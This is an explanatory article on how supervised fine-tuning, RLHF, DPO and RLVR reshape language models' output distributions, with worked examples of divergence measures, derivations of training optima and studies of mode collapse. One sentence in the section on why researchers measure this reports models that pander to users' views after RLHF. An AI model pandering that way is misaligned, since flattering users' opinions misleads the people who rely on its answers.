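# Measuring how fine-tuning methods change the output distributions of language models

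## Output distributions and the ways to compare two of them

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response that its vocabulary can form. These probabilities, under stated sampling settings, are the model's output distribution. We can see the distribution by asking a model the same question a hundred times. One reply might appear in most of the runs, a few others less often, and an unusual one occasionally.

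Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, changes a model's output distribution. Developers want much of this change, but not all of it. The best-known side effect is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on far fewer kinds of response than they should. Judging whether outputs are too concentrated requires comparing the fine-tuned model's distribution with a reference distribution. The reference may come from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, human-written text, people's answers to a survey, or a stated target. Researchers use several metrics to measure the difference between the two distributions, and these can give conflicting results.

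### From next tokens to whole responses

Language models generate text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a score (a logit) for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the routine draws a special token that ends the response.

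Because every step has a probability, the whole response has one too, the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. If a response's two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the end marker then has probability 0.9, the response has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the next-token probabilities determine the probability of every sequence, and vice versa. Aboulalaâ also warns that a high probability means a sequence is typical of the text the model learned from, not that it is correct.

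Nobody can write out such a distribution in full. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of twenty tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Researchers therefore either sample responses or ask questions with a few permitted answers and read off each answer's probability.

### Temperature and top-p

The network's scores do not settle what comes out, because the sampling routine can reshape the probabilities before drawing. Temperature, written $T$, divides every score before the softmax:

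$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature $T$ below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Top-k sampling instead keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.

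Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below adds the number of tokens that remain after top-p filtering at 0.8.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Kept at top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 2 |
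| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 3 |

The settings interact because common software applies the temperature before truncating, as does *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026). Raising the temperature therefore enlarges the set of tokens that top-p keeps but doesn't change the set that top-k keeps. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) treats all these rules as functions that take in one distribution and return another. A model with top-p is then, strictly, a different language model from the same network without it, so the definition of an output distribution has to include the settings.

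### Base models and what comes after them

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops.

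Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example responses and continue next-token training on them. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the objective is to minimise the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of example response $y$ given prompt $x$. According to *WildTrace* (2026), the loss usually counts only the response tokens, and the prompt serves as context.

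In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well. A penalty on the KL divergence (defined below) from the starting model limits how far the model drifts. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that RLHF lets models go beyond reproducing the distribution of their training data, towards text that evaluators rate more highly. Unlike a collection of example responses, a reward score contains no information about how often each kind of response occurs.

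Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a rule-based reward, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) distinguishes RLVR from RLHF by this difference in the source of the reward.

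Few current assistants are trained with only one method. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers run a shared SFT stage, train separate specialist models with more SFT and a great deal of reinforcement learning, and then merge the specialists into one model by further training. Kimi K3 had nine specialists. Comparing such an assistant with its base model measures the combined effect of all these steps, so researchers need intermediate checkpoints to attribute a change to a particular method.

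### A question with three answers

Suppose a survey asks how often people do something and offers three ordered answers: often, sometimes and never. The distribution of people's answers, $p$, is 60, 30 and 10 per cent. When a fine-tuned model is sampled many times on the same question, the distribution of its answers, $q$, is 95, 4 and 1 per cent. On a test that compares only the most common answer, $p$ and $q$ match perfectly, because that answer is "often" in both.

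Entropy measures how unpredictable a single draw is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Three equally likely options have an entropy of 1.10 nats. The people's answers have an entropy of 0.90 nats and the model's 0.22, so the model's answers vary far less. But entropy describes one distribution at a time, and the model's entropy would be the same if 95 per cent of its answers had been "never".

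Cross-entropy brings the two together. It is the average of $-\log q$ over the answers that people actually give, and a line of algebra splits it into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i + \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

In the example, the cross-entropy of 1.46 nats is the sum of the entropy $H(p)$, 0.90, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, 0.56. The entropy depends only on the human answers, so training the model cannot change it. Any training that lowers the cross-entropy on those answers therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. A cross-entropy reported without the reference's entropy is hard to interpret, because a perfect model of a more varied population could also have a cross-entropy of 1.46 nats.

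### KL divergence in two directions

KL divergence is the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, and its value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, averages over the reference distribution $p$, while reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, averages over the model's distribution $q$. In the example, the forward KL is 0.56 nats and the reverse KL is 0.33 nats.

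The gap comes from the individual terms of each sum. In the forward direction, "sometimes" contributes 0.60 and "never" 0.23, because people give these answers much more frequently than the model does, while "often" subtracts 0.28. The reverse direction averages over the model's own answers, which are nearly all "often", so that option contributes 0.44 and the other two contribute little. Forward KL thus responds strongly when the model neglects answers that are common in the reference, and reverse KL when the model favors answers that are rare in it. Here the model overuses an answer that is already popular, so reverse KL stays moderate even though the model assigns very little probability to the answers of two fifths of the population.

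In the extreme case, the model assigns zero probability to an answer that some people give, and the forward KL is infinite, however rare the answer. Top-p and top-k sampling are designed to create such zeros. Meister and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between recall (covering what the reference contains) and precision (producing only what the reference makes likely). Forward KL rewards recall, while reverse KL rewards precision.

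Many papers summarise this by calling forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Those labels describe the results of training a model to minimise each divergence, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) links the difference to model families that are not expressive enough to match the reference. Both divergences are zero if and only if the two distributions are equal.

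For whole responses, the KL divergence is a sum over every possible string. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this sum cannot in general be computed exactly, so practitioners estimate it from samples. The total also adds up token by token, so a per-response figure is very different from a per-token figure.

### Distances and coincidences

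Total variation distance is easier to read:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. In the example it is 0.35, the 35 points that the model has added to "often" and taken from the other options. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the order of the two distributions. Meister and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so their values are twice as large. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' sampled answers with Americans' answers to 59 economic survey questions. Average total variation was 0.25 to 0.27 for three base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for their post-trained versions.

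Total variation ignores the distance between options. If people answer 60/30/10, a model that answers 25/65/10 and one that answers 25/30/45 both score 0.35, because each has 35 points in the wrong place. But the first has shifted them from "often" to "sometimes" and the second from "often" to "never". Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues raised this objection in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) and used the Wasserstein distance instead, which multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it travels. For ordered options, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The running totals are 60 and 90 per cent for people and 95 and 99 per cent for a model that answers 95/4/1, so the distance is 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44 option steps. For the first two models, the distances are 0.35 and 0.70.

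The choice of distance measure can change whether a model appears to beat a baseline. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base models with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. Over 21 combinations of model and population group, the base models beat the uniform guess 20 times on Wasserstein distance but only 11 times on total variation. The base models often missed the exact share for each option but put the probability near the right place on the scale.

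Wasserstein distance assumes that the step from "often" to "sometimes" is as large as the step from "sometimes" to "never", and it makes no sense for options without an order, such as religions or parties. For questions with unordered options, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses total variation, the special case of Wasserstein distance in which any two different options are one unit apart. The paper also divides Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value, which changes the example's score from 0.44 to 0.22. Figures from different papers may therefore need converting before they can be compared.

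Collision probability takes another route and asks how often two independent draws coincide:

$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Two random people agree 46 per cent of the time, and two runs of the model agree 90 per cent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the ratio of these rates, called the collision ratio, to diagnose mode collapse. Here it is about 1.97. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the reference, and a higher ratio means that it is less varied. The inverse of the collision probability gives an effective number of choices, which is 2.2 for people and 1.1 for the model in this example. The paper found similar ratios in real models. Across three large surveys, three of the four small instruction-tuned models tested had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 before any training on survey answers. For long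 texts, which almost never repeat exactly, the paper uses a graded measure of similarity instead of exact matches.

The collision ratio measures only variety. The table compares the people's 60/30/10 distribution with the original model and three variants: the same model sampled at temperature 2, the same model with a top-p of 0.9 (treating each answer as a single token), and a model with its probabilities in reverse order.

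| | Model, 95/4/1 | Temperature 2, 76/16/8 | Top-p 0.9, 100/0/0 | Reversed, 1/4/95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top answer as people | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.56 | 0.07 | infinite | 2.84 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 2.02 |
| Wasserstein (steps) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| Collision ratio | 1.97 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 1.97 |

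The reversed model gets the population almost entirely wrong but has the same collision ratio as the original. Changing the temperature, without any training, more than halves the total variation. Top-p looks like a small adjustment by most of these measures, but it makes the forward KL infinite.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of two distributions can differ by at most the square root of the forward KL. In the example, the difference is 0.44 and the bound is 0.75. A forward KL close to zero therefore rules out serious mode collapse, but a collision ratio of 1 does not guarantee a low forward KL, because the model may prefer different answers than before.

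These measures all compare answers one question at a time, so a model can match the shares on each of two policies without reproducing the fact that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a model answer like a given demographic group. Fine-tuning on text from the group came closer to the answer shares in the World Values Survey, while telling the model in the prompt whom to imitate did marginally better on the correlations between questions. Neither method reproduced the human pattern of correlations.

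### Why researchers measure this

One practical reason is that political scientists, psychologists and economists have tried using language models as stand-ins for human participants. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating groups of people, scores models by total variation because a simulated population should reproduce the spread of answers as well as the most common one. A researcher who replaced the people in the example with the model would get the most common answer right but miss nearly everyone who disagrees with it.

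People also use models to write stories and to brainstorm, where the damage is hard to see from any single conversation because each writer may be content with an idea that hundreds of others have also received. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier findings that stories written with AI help resemble one another more than stories written without it.

For opinions and values, the concern is fairness. Williams and colleagues argue that fitting AI systems to a single conception of human values risks marginalising minority views. In the example, a tenth of the population answers "never", but that answer's share has shrunk to a hundredth in the model's output. Whether an assistant should match a population's answers depends on the question, since few people want an assistant that gives a false answer as often as the public does. Comparing the distributions shows how much of each view remains, but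 it cannot settle whether the assistant should match the population.

Finally, developers want to know what unintended effects training had. Casper and colleagues collected reports of models that became more politically biased after RLHF, and of models that pander to the user's views. They considered it unclear what caused the bias and how much RLHF contributed to the pandering. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the entropy of the first response token in the Tülu 3 models built on Llama 3.1 8B, from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Entropy fell at every stage, although the training objectives were to imitate good responses (SFT), favour preferred ones (DPO) and get checkable answers right (RLVR).

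## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should do in theory

Each training method has a target, the distribution that a perfectly trained model would reach. For SFT the target is the distribution of the example responses, and for RLHF it is a compromise between matching the starting model and maximizing the reward. Both targets have short derivations and can be used to predict how varied a model's responses should be after training.

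### Supervised fine-tuning copies its examples

SFT minimises cross-entropy on example responses, which is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the examples to the model. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough network, the forward KL reaches zero, and the model produces each response as often as it appears in the training data.

The optimum of this objective matches the distribution of the training examples, whether narrow or wide. If the examples are the 60/30/10 survey answers from the previous section, the SFT optimum has the same shares, even for a model that started at 95/4/1. If a company's guidelines lead all its writers to open with the same polite sentence, the optimal model always opens with that sentence. If the examples come from another model, SFT copies that model's output patterns too.

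Some developers generate many responses and fine-tune on only those that score well. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, interpret this filtering as choosing a new target distribution with most of its probability on high-reward responses, and SFT as fitting that target by forward KL. A loss of variety after SFT may therefore come entirely from the training examples, and researchers can only find out by measuring variety in the examples as well as in the model's outputs.

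### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

If a training algorithm maximised reward alone, the best possible model would give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, which is usually the model after SFT. For a single prompt, the objective is

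$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and taking out a factor of $-\beta$ gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The last two terms look like the logarithm of a distribution that does not yet sum to 1. Dividing by the total $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ turns it into one:

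$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the model being trained, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the starting model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. *GIST* (2026) uses the same identity for RLVR, where the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

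Suppose the starting model answers "often" 60% of the time, "sometimes" 30% and "never" 10%, and that "never" earns a reward of 0.2 while the other answers earn 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on "never" grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before normalization, and the optimum is 37% "often", 18% "sometimes" and 45% "never". "Often" remains twice as likely as "sometimes" because the two have the same reward. The reward and $\beta$ enter the formula only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards.

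Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 is then equivalent to counting the same evidence ten times.

Reinforcement learning can also widen a distribution, given suitable rewards. Setting $r(y) = \beta \log(p(y)/\pi_0(y))$ makes the optimum equal to any chosen distribution $p$, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to recover a known mixture exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$, rewards of about −0.05, 0.20 and 0.23 for three responses would move their probabilities from 95%, 4% and 1% to 60%, 30% and 10%. *MaD-RL* (2026) computes its rewards from a known target and from counts of the model's own sampled answers. Ordinary preference rewards do not correct for how often the model already gives a response.

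### How a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers one response to another:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the fitted gap in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability. In the RLHF optimum, the ratio of A's probability to B's is then $\exp(0.405/\beta)$, or $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the ratio is 1.5, so A gets 60 per cent of their combined probability, matching the share of raters who prefer it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, and A gets 98.3 per cent.

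Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for RLHF and DPO, and report that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies their formula to three levels of agreement among raters. Each entry is the probability that the optimal policy gives the favoured answer when the answers start out equally likely.

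| $\beta$ | 51/49 preference | 60/40 preference | 80/20 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 94.1% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 88.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | ≈100% | ≈100% |

Slocum and colleagues apply the result to word choice as well as to opinions. They expect the optimum to use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if a person has no strong preference between them. This holds at $\beta = 0.01$ but not at $\beta = 0.1$, the upper end of their range, where a 51/49 preference only becomes 60/40.

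The starting model limits the amplification. If it gives the favoured answer only 10 per cent of the time, a 60/40 preference at $\beta = 0.1$ raises that to 86.5 per cent.

Whether the amplification does harm depends on why raters disagree. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. Sharpening removes such error, as a majority vote would. But when raters' opinions really differ, it removes the minority's view, and in problem-solving it can remove the approach that would have worked. In their example, 60 per cent of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40 per cent use another. A model that always tries the majority's technique will keep failing if only the other one works.

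They blame the KL penalty, which combines a reward for entropy with a reward for answers that are likely under the starting model. Because $\beta$ controls both, raising it restores variety only by keeping the model closer to the starting model. Their alternative gives the entropy term its own coefficient, $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the model's answers follow the raters' shares, weighted by the starting model's probabilities raised to the power $\beta$. They found that settings between this and standard training worked best in practice, because quality began to fall when $\alpha$ was high.

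### When the target itself is concentrated

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what a perfect optimiser would produce under the settings developers commonly use. They compare any two responses by dividing their optimal probabilities, which cancels $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, a setting the paper describes as common, the better response becomes $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. A reward model rarely gives two good stories exactly the same score, so small differences are enough to leave one story with nearly all the probability.

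RLVR avoids that problem by giving all correct answers the same reward, but this makes the last term zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the starting model. If the starting model produced one correct solution a hundred times as often as another, the optimal model does too, at any value of $\beta$. When both rewards and starting probabilities differ, the two responses become equally likely at some value of $\beta$. In one of the paper's simulations, a response with reward 1.0 had a starting log probability of −5.95, and a response with reward 0.75 had −4.05. The formula puts the crossover at $0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$, and the more likely response did change between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

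Replacing the penalty with forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, might seem to solve the problem, given its "mode-covering" label. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has a different form,

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. (This version assumes that the starting model can already produce a highest-reward response.) As $\beta$ shrinks, this optimum concentrates on the highest rewards too, but far more slowly. In the 60/40 example, the favoured answer gets 89.2 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$ instead of 98.3. At $\beta = 0.01$ the other answer keeps 1.2 per cent, where the usual penalty leaves it with about one chance in $4 \times 10^{17}$.

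*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the choice of divergence is a neglected remedy for lost diversity in RLVR. The calculation above partly supports this for responses with different rewards. However, both penalties preserve the starting ratio between equally correct answers, so any benefit there would have to come from the course of training, not from the optimum. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward penalty has the same optimum as the usual penalty with a transformed reward, which makes it hard to separate the direction of the penalty from the scale of the rewards.

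GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, MARA, adds a bonus to each good response that the starting model rarely gives, just large enough to make all good responses equally likely at the optimum. They tested it on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with creative questions. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and 4.14 and 4.62 after the two versions of MARA. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the decreases under the standard algorithms are too small to distinguish from noise. A second measure of diversity, based on the responses' meaning, fell under every method, including MARA.

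### Non-zero probability is not variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. An exponential is always positive, so the optimum gives some probability to every response that the starting model does. The paper calls this result "Avoidance of Mode Collapse". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise credits the KL penalty with avoiding distribution collapse.

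Both results are correct because they concern different properties. The penalty rules out a model that can give only one response, but it still allows a model that almost always gives the same one. In the 60/40 example at $\beta = 0.01$, the less popular answer keeps a probability of about $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the effective number of choices falls from 2 to 1.03. The softmax already gives every token a positive probability throughout training, so a guarantee of non-zero probability does not distinguish a varied model from a repetitive one. The adversarial training paper itself notes that its optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses as the penalty approaches zero.

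### The pull of expected reward during training

The optimum cannot explain everything that GX-Chen and colleagues observed. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. But all but one of the standard runs, across penalties from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds, ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, and any that settled on 2 reversed a preference that the optimum would have kept.

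Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate a cause in the way training increases expected reward. They analyse a softmax over possible outcomes that follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. If $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

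In reinforcement learning, the push on an outcome is its advantage multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, probabilities of 50 and 30 per cent, and a wrong answer 20 per cent. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A's push is 0.10 and B's is 0.06, so A gains on B only because it was more common to begin with. As A's lead grows, its push becomes larger relative to B's.

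Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable and say the ratio grows exponentially, which overstates the equal-reward case. As the wrong answer disappears, the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero and the drift slows. If every answer earns the same reward, there is no drift. The theorem also covers expected reward without a KL penalty. They accept that a penalty opposes the pressure, but say it needs careful tuning. Their analysis is therefore most relevant when $\beta$ is very small, as it was in the 1-or-2 experiment.

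Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. They tested it on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, put most of its probability in one region even with an entropy bonus. The modified version covered all four, and its distance from the target fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the gain was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

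### Raters who prefer familiar text

In RLHF, the preference data may add a further push in the same direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as the response's true usefulness plus $\alpha$ times its log probability under the base model, with a noise term. Substituting this into the RLHF optimum, with the base model as the starting model, gives

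$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the starting distribution much as a low temperature does. If two jokes are equally good and the starting model produces them in a ratio of 60 to 40, a $\gamma$ of 2 changes the ratio to 69 to 31. Without the bias, the ratio between equally useful responses would stay the same.

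Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. Using probabilities from two base models, the estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

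The direction of the effect is clear, but the estimates cannot be used directly in the formula because they are based on the average log probability per token, while $\gamma$ applies to the probability of the whole response. Two equally correct responses may also differ in usefulness. The more typical one may be better organised or easier to follow, so part of the estimated bias could be a sensible preference for clear writing.

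If the typicality bias is real, better reward models will not remove it, because a perfect model of the raters would reproduce their preference for familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more of the same preference data will not help either. RLVR uses no raters, so it has no typicality bias of this kind, and any collapse it causes needs another explanation.

### Best-of-n sampling as a comparison case

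Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the starting model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, so its effect on the output distribution can be derived from probability alone.

Rank the starting model's responses by reward on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1, so that a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. Its KL divergence from the starting model is

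$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

When the best of $n$ sampled responses is kept, the KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$. The true value can be lower when the set of possible responses is finite, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses the gap. No response can become more than $n$ times as likely as before, because each of the $n$ draws has only its original chance of producing it.

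These limits make best-of-n a useful reference point. If an RLHF model is 20 nats from its starting model, it has moved further than best-of-n could with a billion samples. A small KL divergence does not guarantee variety, though. For two equally likely answers with different rewards, best-of-16 returns the lower-scoring one only if all sixteen draws produce it, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts. The output has almost no variety left, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.69 nats. Best-of-n also depends only on how the rewards rank, so a 51/49 preference has the same effect as an 80/20 one. With six draws, the favoured answer already has a probability of 98.4 per cent, about what RLHF gives it at $\beta = 0.1$ for a 60/40 preference.

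### Do the two methods penalise opposite errors?

A popular explanation for these differences uses the two directions of KL divergence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that pre-training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(H \,\|\, M)$, where $H$ is the distribution of human text and $M$ is the model. This heavily penalises a model that misses things people write, but only indirectly penalises one that writes things no person would. They suggest that RLHF minimises the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, H)$, provided that human approval measures how probable a response is under $H$. RLHF would then remove unnatural text but do little to make the model cover everything people write. SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, so the argument would extend to a comparison of SFT with RLHF.

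The half about prediction is correct, with the example responses in place of all human text when it comes to SFT. The half about RLHF does not follow, even if approval works as they assume. Reverse KL to the human distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, H) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}[\log H(y)] - H_{\text{entropy}}(M)$$

A reward of $\log H(y)$ includes the first term but not the entropy. RLHF adds a KL penalty instead, and its optimum is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,H(y)^{1/\beta}$. Suppose people answer 60/30/10 and the starting model matches them. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum is 78/20/2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum gives "often" 99.95 per cent of the time, which raises the reverse KL to the human distribution from zero to about 0.5 nats.

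RLHF minimises the reverse KL to its own target $\pi^*$, which equals the human distribution only for the special correcting reward described earlier. The direction of the KL also matters less than the argument implies. GX-Chen and colleagues used both directions to fit models to a distribution with two peaks. A single bell curve covered one peak under reverse KL and spread across both under forward KL, but a flexible distribution approximated both peaks in either case. *GIST* notes that the same RLHF target can also be used to train with forward KL.

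Lambert describes a case in which reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities better than SFT, although the label "mode-covering" for SFT's forward KL might suggest the opposite. SFT covers only what its examples contain, and fitting a new task can pull probability away from everything else. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and can change its behaviour on the new task while leaving the old abilities alone.

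A weaker version of the claim still holds. A model trained by prediction with limited capacity or data will put some probability on responses that no person would give. Reward models should give many of these responses low scores, and RLHF should then remove them. If so, models trained by prediction should tend to be too varied and RLHF models too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues caution that fine-tuned models can err in either direction, depending on the model and the dataset, so the direction has to be measured.

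### What the derivations leave out

The SFT result assumes that the model is trained on many responses to each prompt, but real datasets often contain only one. The model then reaches the lowest possible loss on that prompt by memorising the single response, which leaves no variety. It can learn a realistic spread of responses only by sharing information between similar prompts, and the formula does not describe how well a network does this. Skobelev and colleagues analyse part of the resulting error through the bias and variance of repeated fits.

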